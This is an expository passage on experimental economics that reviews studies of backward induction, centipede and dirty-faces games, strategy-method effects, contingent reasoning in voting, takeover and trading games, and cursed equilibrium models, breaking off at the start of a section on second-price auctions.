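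Even a player who reads the tree correctly has to decide whether to rely on the other player. Wang also describes a 1994 experiment by Beard and Beil, in which player 1 could take a safe $9.75 or let player 2 choose between giving him $3 and giving him $10. Player 2 earned 25 cents more by giving him the $10. For player 1 to do better on average by trusting her, he needed to be more than 96.4 percent sure that she would give him the $10. Of the 35 people in his role, 66 percent took the safe option, with good reason, since player 2 gave the $10 only 83 percent of the time. When the safe option fell to $7, only 20 percent took it, and every player 2 who had the choice gave the $10.

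### A simultaneous mechanism against its sequential counterpart

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, tested Glazer and Rubinstein's argument on two mechanisms. In the underlying game, two players each choose a or b. If both choose a, each gets 100 points, if both choose b, each gets 200, and if they differ, neither gets anything. The organiser wants both to choose a, even though that is worse for both of them. Each mechanism splits the game into ten pieces, each worth a tenth of the points, and adds a fine of 50 points.

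In Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima's simultaneous mechanism, each player submits a sequence of ten choices. The player whose first b comes earlier pays the fine, and both pay if they tie. Opening with b is a dominated plan. If the other player also opens with b, switching to a loses 20 points on that piece but avoids the fine. If the other player opens with a, switching gains 10 points and at worst leaves the fine in place. Once both players open with a, the same reasoning applies to the second piece, and so on until no b is left.

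In Glazer and Perry's sequential mechanism, the players take turns and see every earlier choice. Whoever chooses b last pays the fine. The second player should therefore finish with a, the first player should anticipate this and make her own last choice a, and the same reasoning applies backward through all twenty moves. Glazer and Rubinstein explain that this sequential counterpart exists because a single guide solves the simultaneous mechanism for all preferences. The two versions have different tables because they differ in what players see and who pays the fine.

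Business students at Penn State University played one of the two versions, with five sessions for each. They played 17 rounds, almost always against a new opponent, with three rounds for practice. A game counted as a success for the theory if both players chose a throughout.

| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted outcome, first paid round** | 0% | 7% |
| **Predicted outcome, last round** | 30% | 18% |
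| **Predicted outcome, all paid rounds** | 15% | 10% |
| **Share of a choices, average of sessions** | 68% | 53% |

The sequential version did no better overall. The differences favour the simultaneous version, but most are not statistically significant because sessions varied so much (from 0 to 37 percent in one version and from 0 to 31 percent in the other). Nearly everyone took the first step of the reasoning. Players avoided the dominated opening in 95 percent of the simultaneous sequences, and second players avoided the dominated ending in 98 percent of the sequential ones. But they stopped reasoning after a few more steps, as people also do in the centipede game, a longer game of alternating moves.

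These results don't measure understanding alone. Two players who ignore the theory and submit only b in the simultaneous version earn 150 points each after the fine, while two who follow it earn 100. Someone who understood the mechanism perfectly but expected her opponent to stop early would do well to stop early too. Sefton and Yavaş, who had tested the simultaneous mechanism in 1996, called this an "extremely special" problem because the organiser wants an outcome that is worse for everyone. In that earlier test, splitting the game into 8 or 12 pieces gave the players more places to stop and worked less well than splitting it into 4, although the fine was large enough in theory only with 8 or 12.

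### Three stages and a fine

Fewer steps should make a mechanism easier to follow. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that mechanisms with at most three stages can implement almost any rule in settings with at least one private good. Their trees can include simultaneous moves, which Glazer and Rubinstein exclude from Proposition 2.

A typical application is a contract between a buyer and a seller who both know how good a product is but can't prove it in court. In the version that Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested, the product is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the fair price is half its value. The mechanism works as follows:

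1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If nobody objects, he pays 35 or 10.
2. The seller can challenge the announcement, and the buyer then pays a fine of 25.
3. After a challenge, the buyer gets a counter-offer, at a price of 75 if he announced "high" and 25 if he announced "low". If he accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine. If he refuses, the seller also pays 25 and nobody gets the product.

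Suppose the product is worth 70 and the buyer announces "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer is left with 20 if he accepts the counter-offer and −25 if he refuses, so he accepts. The seller would therefore earn 50 by challenging or 10 by keeping quiet, so she challenges. The buyer can expect 20 from lying and 35 from telling the truth.

Participants played the later stages almost exactly as backward induction predicts. Buyers always refused the counter-offer after a truthful announcement and accepted it over 90 percent of the time after a lie. Sellers challenged over 90 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of truthful announcements. Yet buyers with a valuable product lied more than 30 percent of the time. Many feared that sellers would challenge the truth, which would cost them at least 25. Given the payoffs, a buyer who expects a truthful announcement to be challenged more than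 a quarter of the time is better off lying, even if he is certain of being caught. The fear was exaggerated, but most buyers shared it, including most of those who told the truth. Much of the honesty that Aghion and colleagues observed therefore came from the buyers themselves rather than the incentives.

Lying fell sharply when the rules no longer let the seller challenge an announcement of "high". The buyer then had less need to predict what the seller would do. The change helped less when the traders' information about the product was slightly unreliable, and in the original mechanism even information that was right 99 percent of the time increased lying.

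The parameters in that experiment made retaliation expensive for buyers. In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) tested a similar mechanism in which the seller first decides how much effort to put into the product and the buyer can understate its value slightly. Buyers refused about 80 percent of counter-offers, although accepting would have earned them more. A buyer has already paid the fine when he receives the counter-offer, so refusing after a small lie costs him little but costs the seller a lot. Sellers anticipated this and rarely challenged small lies, so buyers told them, especially buyers who had shown a strong inclination to retaliate in a questionnaire two weeks earlier.

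Lowering the fine did not fix the mechanism. Buyers still refused 65 percent of counter-offers after small understatements, and only 34.5 percent of announcements were truthful. When traders could opt out, they kept the mechanism in just 36 percent of cases. They could have understood the tree and still behaved this way, because the theory left out their wish to get even. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) add that wish to the model in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* and use it to design a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency in the laboratory.

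Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, instead used a two-stage mechanism that relies on simultaneous reports. Its theoretical guarantee requires players to be rational and to start out expecting each other to be rational, but it doesn't depend on what they would believe after a surprising move. The guarantee also holds when there is a little uncertainty about the facts. In experiments, the mechanism led to more truth-telling and more efficient trades than various earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

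## Centipede and dirty-faces games: the same game played as a tree and as a table

The usual test of whether people can carry backward induction through many steps is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns. On each turn, a player can take the larger of two shares of a prize, which ends the game and leaves the smaller share to the other player, or pass, which hands over the turn and usually makes the prize grow. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, give payoff rules for several families of such games. One of them produces this version with four moves:

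| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes at move 1** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 2 takes at move 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Player 1 takes at move 3** | 4 | 2 |
| **Player 2 takes at move 4** | 3 | 5 |
| **Nobody takes** | 6 | 4 |

At move 4, player 2 prefers 5 to 4 and takes. Player 1 expects this and takes at move 3, because 4 is more than 3. For the same reason, player 2 takes at move 2 and player 1 takes at move 1. The game ends with payoffs of 2 and 0, although both players would do better if it ended at move 3 or later.

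Each player has four full plans, which the reduced table merges into three, so each just names the move at which to stop:

| | Take at move 2 | Take at move 4 | Never take |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take at move 1** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Take at move 3** | 1, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| **Never take** | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 6, 4 |

Elimination first removes player 2's "never take", then player 1's "never take", then "take at move 4" and finally "take at move 3". This leaves the same solution.

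People rarely play the backward-induction outcome in either format, and they may have good reasons. When player 2 reaches move 2, she has just seen player 1 pass, which backward induction rules out. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, note that she may do better to depart from backward induction if she doubts that he will be rational later. A player who has only the table could have the same doubt, but without having seen anyone pass.

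### Asking for plans instead of moves

Whether the format matters is a practical question for experimenters. Under the strategy method, which Selten pioneered in 1967, participants state in advance what they would do at every point where they might have to decide. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If they play live and the responder rejects $2, the experimenter doesn't learn how she would have answered $4. Asking her in advance about every possible offer provides both answers. Most experimenters simplify the task further by asking for reduced plans. They justify both practices with the thesis that the table contains everything strategically relevant.

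Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness surveyed the evidence on this method in 2011. Of 29 comparisons between live decisions and plans, 16 found no difference, four found a difference and nine had mixed results. This is somewhat reassuring for experimenters, but the comparisons cover a wide range of games and do not explain why the format matters in some and not in others.

Nagel and Tang were the first to run the centipede game as a table, in 1998. Their game had 12 moves, and each player chose one of seven plans, either to stop at one of six points or never to stop. Only 0.5 percent of the outcomes matched the theoretical solution. From this, Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, infer that a failure to reason backward through a tree cannot be the only reason people pass. Nagel and Tang suspected that play might differ substantially between the two formats,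 but they had no games played move by move for comparison.

García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík compared the two formats in 2020 using four centipede games, with different participants for each format. Live play ended earlier than play by stated plans in three of the games, and the format made no difference in the fourth. Kawagoe and Takizawa had found no difference in an earlier comparison, but their participants played the same game in one format right after the other. Hu and colleagues suspect that these participants repeated their choices.

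### A model in which the number of options matters

Standard theory predicts the same play in both formats, so a theory that explains why play differs has to drop one of its assumptions. Lin and Palfrey drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. Their model, which Battigalli examines, extends the older cognitive hierarchy model from simultaneous games to trees. Level-0 players choose each available action with equal probability. Level-1 players believe that everyone else is at level 0 and respond as well as they can. Level-2 players believe that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Each player is right about the relative numbers of the less sophisticated types but wrongly assumes that nobody else reasons as far as she does.

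In a tree, players revise these beliefs as they watch each other move. Suppose that player 2 in the four-move game initially thinks player 1 is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. A level-1 player 1 passes at move 1 because he expects player 2 to move at random, which makes waiting profitable. A level-0 player 1 passes only half the time. After seeing a pass, player 2 should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that he is at level 0 from a half to a third. She can foresee such revisions, so learning alone does not make a tree differ from a table.

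The difference comes from the level-0 players, who choose at random. As in Slantchev's game, merging duplicate plans makes them less likely to end the game at their first turn, so they stop later in the table. More sophisticated players always allow for a random opponent, so they have more reason to wait too. Lin and Palfrey prove that, for a wide class of centipede games, their model predicts earlier endings in live play than with reduced plans, whatever the mix of levels in the population. The model also predicts the pattern that García-Pola and colleagues observed, including the lack of an effect in the fourth game.

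In an example from Battigalli, the format can reverse a player's choice. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. If he continues, player 2 can either end the game with nothing for either player or go on to a last choice between 7 for each player and nothing for either.

- In the tree, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to go on half the time and then pick the good option half the time. Continuing is worth a quarter of 7, or 1.75, so he stops.
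- In the reduced table, player 2 has three plans, which are to end the game, to go on and choose well, and to go on and choose badly. A level-1 player 1 expects each of them a third of the time. Continuing is worth a third of 7, or about 2.33, so he continues.

### Which table?

Player 2 has four full plans in this game, because even a plan that ends it immediately includes one of two choices at the last move. If she picks one of the four at random, she reaches the good outcome a quarter of the time, as in the tree. Battigalli's proof that the tree and the full table lead to the same prediction generalises this. Choosing at random at each decision gives every full plan the same probability, so level-1 players face the same odds in both versions. The proof then extends the result to higher levels, one at a time.

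The predicted difference therefore depends on an assumption about level-0 players, who choose without thinking. If they chose "end the game" twice as often as each of the other two reduced plans, because it stands for two full plans, the prediction for this example would be the same in every format. Lin and Palfrey defend equal probabilities on the grounds that the same assumption applies to every game without adjustment, but they acknowledge that many others are possible.

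Battigalli also identifies the trees for which merging plans does no harm, namely those in which all of a player's reduced plans stand for the same number of full plans. This is always true if no player moves more than once on any path, as in the market entry game and the ultimatum game. Consistent with this, Robert Oxoby and Kendra McLeish found no significant difference between live responses and stated plans in the ultimatum game in 2004.

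In the simplest game of Schotter and colleagues, each player moves at most once, so the model predicts the same play in the tree and the table. But first movers let the other player choose far more often in the tree, and the number of available plans can't explain that difference.

In another model of limited reasoning for trees, from Schipper and Zhou's *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), a player assumes at each point that her opponent is as sophisticated as his moves so far allow. Battigalli notes that his equivalence result does not hold for this model, but that combining a player's consecutive moves changes this model's predictions too.

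### Three formats for one game

Hu and colleagues tested both halves of the theory by adding the full table to the comparison. They used six centipede games with six moves each. In live play, each player had up to three decisions. In the full-plan format, players chose their moves for all three of their turns at once, including turns their own earlier choices ruled out, which gave eight possible plans. In the reduced format, they picked one of four stopping plans. Everyone saw the same drawing of the tree, so the drawing could not cause differences between formats.

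The 192 participants, at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Irvine, played every game in every format. Hu and colleagues noted the move at which each game ended, recording it as 7 if nobody took, and matched plans using the same pairs of participants as in live play.

| | Live play | Full plans | Reduced plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average ending** | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

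As predicted, games with reduced plans ended significantly later than the others, and live play and full plans did not differ. The live games always came last, because players learn about their opponents while playing them. Experience might therefore have contributed to the gap between live play and reduced plans. It can't explain the gap between reduced and full plans, because half the sessions began with reduced plans and half with full plans.

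The results are less consistent for individual games. Play ended significantly later with reduced plans than in live play in only two of the six games, the two where the total prize stays constant as players pass. It did not end clearly earlier in any of the six. In one of the two constant-prize games, people also stopped later with full plans than in live play, contrary to the theory.

The model also failed to predict the size of the effects. Hu and colleagues had estimated the mixture of levels from a pilot with 16 people, then chosen three games in which the model predicted a large effect of format and three in which it predicted almost none. Compared with live play, reduced plans delayed the ending by 0.12 moves on average in the first three games and 0.17 in the other three. The model fit the data better when they added a second departure from standard theory, in which people choose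 better options more often than worse ones but not always.

### What another person's silence reveals

In the dirty-faces puzzle, players learn from what others don't do. In J. E. Littlewood's 1953 version, three ladies in a railway carriage all have dirty faces and are all laughing, until one realises that her own face must be dirty too.

In the two-player dirty-faces game, each player can see the other's face but not her own, and both hear an announcement that at least one face is dirty. In each period, both players simultaneously either claim to have a dirty face or wait, and the game ends once somebody claims. A correct claim earns a reward, a wrong one brings a larger penalty, and delay shrinks both.

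1. A player who sees a clean face knows that her own must be the dirty one, so she claims immediately.
2. A player who sees a dirty face can't tell about her own, so she waits.
3. If the other player also waited, he can't have seen a clean face. Her own face must be dirty, and she claims in the second period.

With three dirty faces, the argument takes one more step. Each player reasons that if her face were clean, the other two would be in the two-person puzzle and claim in the second period. When they don't, she claims in the third.

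People find even the short chain of reasoning hard. In Roberto Weber's 2001 experiment, half of the participants failed at the two-step reasoning, although they were students at the California Institute of Technology, which selects for skill at such puzzles. The result is hard to interpret because Chan showed in *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game* (2007) that Weber's payoffs allow several equilibria. Ralph Bayer and Chan ran a new experiment in 2007, with 42 people in the two-person game. Players earned 100 points for correctly claiming to have a dirty face and lost 400 for claiming it wrongly. A player who saw a dirty face had a two-thirds chance of having one too, so claiming without more information lost points on average.

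Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reports their data. Of the players who saw a clean face, 94 percent claimed at once. Of those who saw a dirty face, 21 percent mistakenly claimed at once. Among the players who saw a dirty face and reached the second period, 62 percent claimed then, though all of them should have.

Lin then varied the format. He had 118 undergraduates at Irvine each play 12 versions of a two-person game, with different payoffs and up to five periods. Sixty played live, period by period. The other 58 saw the other player's face and then chose one of six plans, which were to claim in a particular one of the five periods or to always wait.

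| | Live play | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Saw a dirty face, claimed in period 2 after both had waited** | 60.0% | 22.3% |
| **Saw a dirty face, would never claim** | 13.9% | 36.7% |

When players saw a clean face, more than 80 percent claimed immediately, and behaviour did not differ significantly between the formats. Players in that case need only one step of reasoning, which does not involve the other player's behaviour.

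Cognitive hierarchy predicts a difference between the live game and the game with plans when players see a dirty face, because a wait is more informative if random players wait less often. A random player waits in the first period half the time in live play, but five times out of six if he picks among the six plans. Suppose a level-2 player thinks the other player is equally likely to be level 0 or level 1, and starts with a two-thirds chance of having a dirty face. If the other player waits, that chance rises to about 86 percent in the live game, but only to about 81 percent in the game with plans. For some payoffs, only the higher chance justifies a claim.

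The model can also predict later claims in live play. If delay reduces payoffs only slightly, a sophisticated player may wait another period, because continued waiting exposes an opponent who plays at random faster in live play. Lin used this to choose payoffs for which the predictions differ sharply. With one set of payoffs, the model predicted that second-period claims would be 31 percentage points more common in live play, and the observed difference was 31 points. With another set, it predicted that they would be 19 points less common in live play, but they were 43 points more common. With the remaining four sets, it predicted differences of 3 to 7 points, and the observed differences were 30 to 43 points.

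A large effect that hardly responds to the payoffs suggests a cause other than the number of options. A live player has just seen the other one wait, but someone choosing a plan has to notice that "claim in period 2" takes effect only if the other player waits first, and then work out what that wait would reveal. Many participants may have skipped this contingent reasoning and judged their own face by the initial two-thirds chance, which makes never claiming look best. Lin's experiment can't settle the question, because none of its formats had players choose among the full plans, of which there would be 32. He concludes that the model fits the data better than rival accounts in both formats but that other biases probably contribute to the difference.

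### Nearer to the solution or only different

In the dirty-faces game, live play is clearly closer to the theoretical solution at the step that requires the inference, but 40 percent of players still wait when they should claim. Distrust of the other player can't be the whole reason, because people also fail at this reasoning against computer opponents that always play rationally.

In the centipede game, the theoretical solution is to stop at move 1. The average game ended at move 3.86 in live play and 4.00 with reduced plans, so live play was only about 5 percent closer to the solution. An earlier ending is not a sign of better understanding, because in the four-move game player 1 earns more by planning to take at move 3 than by taking at once, as long as fewer than two-thirds of opponents take at move 2. Someone who understands the game and expects others to pass should pass too. When the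 prize grows, earlier endings also leave the players with less money.

Cognitive hierarchy gives no general reason to expect players to do better with the tree, either. In Battigalli's example, the theoretical solution is for player 1 to continue and both players to earn 7, and a level-1 player reaches it with the reduced table but not with the tree.

The two games also differ in what a player can learn from watching others. In the centipede game, the opponent's pass is evidence only about how the opponent thinks, and in theory the player should stop regardless. In the dirty-faces game, a player who sees someone else wait gets evidence about her own face, which she needs to choose correctly.

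## Voting and takeover games: seeing the other side's move instead of imagining it

In the dirty-faces game, a player who sees the other one wait can infer something about her own face, but many people who planned their moves in advance missed this inference. Voters, traders and buyers of companies face similar problems, because the choices of others often depend on facts they would like to know. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in the review *Cognitive Limitations*, call missing such an inference a failure of contingent thinking, but only when people choose well once something directs their attention to the cases that matter.

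When the other side's move is hidden, a player has to find the case in which her choice makes a difference, work out what must be true in that case, and then choose as if it had happened. If she can see the move, she only has to work out what it reveals.

### A vote that matters only in a split

Suppose a jar holds 7 red balls and 3 blue ones, and someone draws one at random. A voter and two computers choose a colour by majority, and the voter wins a prize if the majority's colour matches the ball. She can't see the ball or the computers' votes, but she knows that one computer always votes red and the other always votes for the ball's colour.

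| Ball | Chance | Computers' votes | She votes red | She votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 70% | Red, red | Wins | Wins |
| **Blue** | 30% | Red, blue | Loses | Wins |

The voter should vote blue, which always wins, even though red seems natural because most of the balls are red. If the ball is red, both computers vote red and her vote changes nothing. Her vote matters only when the computers split, and they split only if the ball is blue.

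Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, tested a similar game with students at New York University. Both computers voted red if the ball was red, and each voted blue with a known probability if it was blue, so a split again meant a blue ball. The number of red balls and the probability changed from round to round, but under this rule blue was always the right vote. In some rounds the experimenters swapped the colours in the rule, which made red the right vote. A 2012 draft of the study reports how many people voted correctly in test rounds after 45 rounds of play:

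| | Correct voters |
|---|---|
| **Votes hidden, no feedback** | 22% |
| **Votes hidden, result shown after each round** | 50% |
| **Votes shown, no feedback** | 78% |
| **Votes hidden again, after experience with votes shown** | 21% |

One passage of the draft gives 72 percent instead of 78, but the gap is large either way. Most people could tell what a split meant when they saw one, so their mistake with hidden votes did not come mainly from misunderstanding the computers' rule. The last row describes the same people as the third. After 93 rounds of seeing the votes, they advised others who would have to vote without seeing them, and only about a fifth recommended the right vote.

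Explaining the argument helped less than showing the votes. Two questions that hinted at it had no significant effect. A full written explanation raised the share of correct voters from 28 to 57 percent in the group without feedback. Many people then voted correctly in the explained example but not when the experimenters swapped the colours.

The difficulty also arises when the computers' votes do not depend on the ball's color. In another experiment, the participant won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball, and the computers' rules guaranteed that at least one of them voted red. She would therefore win with a red ball however she voted, and voting blue ensured that she would also win with a blue one. About 65 percent of participants failed to see this.

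### An offer that only the wrong owner accepts

In the takeover game, a company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, who knows which. It is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer, who doesn't know its value. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least as high as the company's value to him.

Suppose she offers 60. An owner whose company is worth 120 refuses, so if her offer is accepted, she gets the poor company, which is worth 30 to her, and loses 30. She would expect to gain 45 if she considered only the average company, which is worth 105 to her. Offering 20 gains her 10 if the company is the poor one and nothing otherwise, or 5 on average. Offering 120 buys either company, with a gain of 60 or a loss of 90, for an average loss of 15. Unless she enjoys risk a great deal, she should offer 20.

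Gary Charness and Dan Levin ran this game in 2009 with a computer as the seller, and many people offered the high price. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa repeated the experiment in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (2019), and only about 20 percent of participants made the offers that suited their attitude to risk. In written advice to future participants, people who had made high offers tended to mention the possible gain of 60 and ignore the possible loss of 90.

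They then removed the uncertainty. In the new version, both companies existed and the buyer made one offer to both owners. An offer of 20 bought only the poor company and gained 10, while an offer of 120 bought both, gaining 60 on one and losing 90 on the other. The sums were the same as before, but the buyer had to add two results instead of weighing two possibilities. The share of participants who chose well more than doubled, and most of the written advice mentioned both companies.

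The improvement looks smaller if we count offers instead of people. According to the *Online Appendices* to the paper, 43 percent of offers equalled the lower value when there was uncertainty, and 54 percent did when there was none. Removing the uncertainty also makes the low offer dominant, so a buyer no longer has to decide how much risk to take. Some of the improvement may come from not having to weigh risk rather than from clearer thinking about the two cases.

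The buyer doesn't see anyone's move in either version, so the experiment doesn't compare a static game with a dynamic one. It does show why a dynamic game might help. A move the player has seen is certain, just as the two companies are.

### Trading before or after the price is known

*Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices* (Ngangoué and Weizsäcker, 2021) compared the two orders in a market. An asset was worth either 40 or 220, with equal chances. Each of two traders received a private signal between 0 and 1, which tended to be higher if the asset was worth 220. The first trader bought or sold at a random price. The second trader's price then went up if the first had bought and down if he had sold, so it carried information about the first trader's signal.

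Suppose the first trader's price is 130, so the second trader's price will be 175 or 85. The second trader has a signal of 0.6, which is mildly good news. On that signal alone, she would value the asset at 148, sell at 175 and buy at 85. But if the price is 175, the first trader probably had good news too, and the expected value given both pieces of news is about 187, so she should buy. At 85, the expected value is about 100, so she should buy then too.

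In one version, the second trader saw the price before deciding whether to buy or sell. In the other, she set a limit before knowing the price, then bought if the price was at or below the limit and sold otherwise. She could also reverse this rule, which gave her the same four plans in both versions, so the two versions had the same payoff table.

The 2019 version of the paper looks at cases where ignoring the information in the price leads to the wrong trade, given how the first traders actually behaved. People made that mistake in 37 percent of these cases when they didn't know the price and in 19 percent when they did. The gap persisted when the second trader's own signal was weak, which made the price more important to her (44 against 22 percent). It also persisted when an automatic rule replaced the first trader (45 against 18 percent).

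The mistakes also make prices less informative. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker calculated the price that a third trader would face if the market maker took both earlier trades at face value. That price would explain 21 percent of the variation in the asset's value when the second trader chose before seeing her own price, and 27 percent when she chose afterwards.

In a 2011 study of bargaining, Juan Carrillo and Thomas Palfrey found that buyers traded more sensibly when they responded to a take-it-or-leave-it price than when both sides named prices at once.

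### Fewer cases, or real ones?

Seeing a price leaves the trader with one case instead of two, and makes that case real instead of imaginary. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker separated these effects with a third version, in which the trader considered one possible price and said whether she would buy or sell if it came up. The rate of mistakes was 28 percent, about halfway between the rates in the other two versions. Both differences are only weakly significant, but they suggest that each effect matters. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) found that contingent thinking also affects beliefs, although in theory people should draw the same conclusion from news whether they have received it or are considering it in advance.

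Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, changed only the description of a game played with the jar of 7 balls of one colour and 3 of the other. One group read the usual rules. Another group read that they would get the prize if the computers agreed, and then chose a vote for the case in which the computers disagreed. Neither group saw the computers' votes. In the first group, 85 percent of votes were wrong, compared with 46 percent in the second.

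This tests the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed. Suppose a person would choose one option over another if she knew that an event had happened, and that both options give the same result if it hasn't. She should then choose the first option even when she doesn't know whether the event has happened.

The principle also applies when there is no other player. In a problem by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in an unknown mixture. People first choose between a bet that pays $10 if the ball drawn is red or blue and one that pays $10 if it is yellow or blue. They then choose between a bet on red alone and a bet on yellow alone. In each question, both bets pay the same if the ball is blue, so someone who picks "yellow or blue" in the first should pick "yellow" in the second. About half the participants picked "yellow or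 blue" and then "red". Economists usually explain this as a dislike of unknown odds. But when participants chose only for the case in which the ball wasn't blue, inconsistent pairs of answers fell from 58 to 28 percent.

Mistakes or inconsistencies fell by about half in four of the five problems that Esponda and Vespa tested, including a sealed-bid auction. In the fifth, a version of Maurice Allais's paradox about lotteries, they rose from 19 to 29 percent, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the same people answered both descriptions, between 20 and 73 percent violated the sure-thing principle, depending on the problem. In Ellsberg's problem, 37 percent became consistent when given the new description, but 13 percent became inconsistent.

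In two of the problems, another group read that their choice mattered only in the important case, but they did not have to choose specifically for it. They did not do significantly better than people who read the standard description. This suggests that people struggle less with knowing which case matters than with reasoning as if it had happened.

### Models of players who learn too little from others

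In 2005 Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a model of this mistake called cursed equilibrium. A cursed player knows how often the others choose each action but underestimates how much their choices depend on what they know. The size of her error is a number χ between 0 and 1, the probability she assigns to another player's choice being unrelated to his information.

In the first voting game, a fully cursed voter (χ = 1) knows that the second computer votes red 70 percent of the time, but she treats its vote as unrelated to the ball. She correctly thinks that a red vote wins 70 percent of the time. She thinks that a blue vote wins when the ball and the second computer's vote match, which she gives a 58 percent chance (49 percent for both red plus 9 percent for both blue), so she votes red. The model predicts a red vote if χ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

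Cursed equilibrium was designed for static games, and Niederle and Vespa note that it is unlikely to predict different mistakes in strategically equivalent formats. Two later models extend it to game trees.

In sequential cursed equilibrium, which Shani Cohen and Li proposed in 2022, players learn from events they have observed but ignore what they could learn from events they only imagine. If the computers' votes are hidden, a fully cursed voter makes the calculation above and votes red. If she sees the computers split their votes, she concludes that the ball is blue and votes blue. The model therefore predicts the large improvement that Esponda and Vespa found when they showed people the votes.

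In Meng-Jhang Fong, Po-Hsuan Lin and Palfrey's cursed sequential equilibrium (2023), by contrast, a player's belief after each observed move is a weighted average of her old belief, with weight χ, and the correct new one, with weight 1 − χ. A voter who sees a split should be certain that the ball is blue, but in this model she still gives red a chance of 0.7 × χ. She votes red if that is more than a half, which again requires χ to be above 5/7, so the model predicts no benefit from seeing the votes in this game.

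Order matters in the second model when information arrives in several steps. In Bayer and Chan's dirty-faces game, a player who sees a dirty face starts with a two-thirds chance that hers is dirty too, and a claim has a positive expected payoff only if she is more than 80 percent sure. Suppose χ is 0.7 and she decides period by period. After the other player waits once, she is 77 percent sure, so she waits. After a second wait she is 84 percent sure, and in a game with at least three periods she claims in the third. If she instead thinks in terms of whole plans, as in the original cursed equilibrium, she learns nothing from the second wait, because anyone who planned to claim immediately would already have done so. She therefore remains 77 percent sure and never claims.

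Lin's participants were indeed more likely never to claim when they chose plans in advance. But a player's belief after the first wait is the same in both versions of the model, so the belief doesn't explain why second-period claims were so much more common in live play.

Cursedness also fails to explain the high offers in the takeover game. A fully cursed buyer thinks that any accepted offer buys a company worth 105 to her on average. She would expect to lose 15 by offering 120 and to gain 85 if an offer of 20 succeeds, so she would correctly offer 20, though for the wrong reason. The 2012 draft makes this point about Charness and Levin's nearly identical numbers. People who offer 120 seem to ignore the bad case altogether, which is a different mistake from misjudging what a seller's acceptance reveals.

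Another objection comes from an auction experiment by Asen Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), which Niederle and Vespa describe. Two bidders each received a number from 0 to 10, and the object was worth the higher number to both. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. The right bid is one's own number, but many people bid more. In a second phase, each person bid against a computer that used her own earlier bids. If mistaken beliefs about other people had caused the overbidding, she should now have bid less. But many people overbid about as much as before, even when they could see their earlier bids. The experiment didn't test whether they would have bid correctly if told that their number was the higher one, which would have shown whether contingent thinking was the problem.

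### When seeing the move doesn't solve the problem

Li's obvious dominance formally models players who cannot reason case by case, but it doesn't predict the mistakes in the first voting game. Niederle and Vespa point out that a blue vote there is certain to win, so it is obviously dominant even with the computers' votes hidden, yet most people voted red. Seeing the computers' votes split seems to help people because it puts them in the case where their own vote matters, which a guaranteed win doesn't do by itself.

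Even then, about a fifth of the participants in the 2014 study failed. People who see a move can also read too much into it. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker estimated how much weight traders gave to the information in the price, on a scale where 1 is correct. Traders who didn't know the price inferred too little from it, with a weight of 0.60, and those who did know it inferred too much, with a weight of 1.85. Seeing the price still led to better trades overall.

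The results with computers may also overstate the benefits of sequential voting in real committees. The 2012 draft cites a study by Nageeb Ali and colleagues (2008) that compared simultaneous and sequential voting among people with private information and found relatively few differences in overall behaviour. Voters in such committees have to guess how the others use their information, and almost any vote makes sense given some guess, so we can't tell from these results whether people reasoned well about the case in which their vote mattered.

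Voting in sequence also can't help everyone equally. The first voter sees no other votes, so she has to imagine the later ones just as she would in a simultaneous ballot. The buyer in the takeover game has the same problem, because she has to commit to a price before the owner answers.

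## The sealed-bid second-price auction and the ascending clock auction

Like the buyer in the takeover game, a bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to commit to a price without seeing anyone else's move. The economist William Vickrey, who analysed the second-price format in 1961, nevertheless expected it to save bidders "mental strain", since each only has to work out what the object is worth to him. Stamp sellers were already using the format by 1893.

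### Bids and exit prices

Suppose an object is worth $10 to a bidder. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, his gain depends on his own bid and on the highest bid among his rivals:

| | Highest rival bid $8 | $9.50 | $10.50 | $12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **He bids $9** | $2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **He bids $10** | $2 | $0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **He bids $11** | $2 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | 0 |

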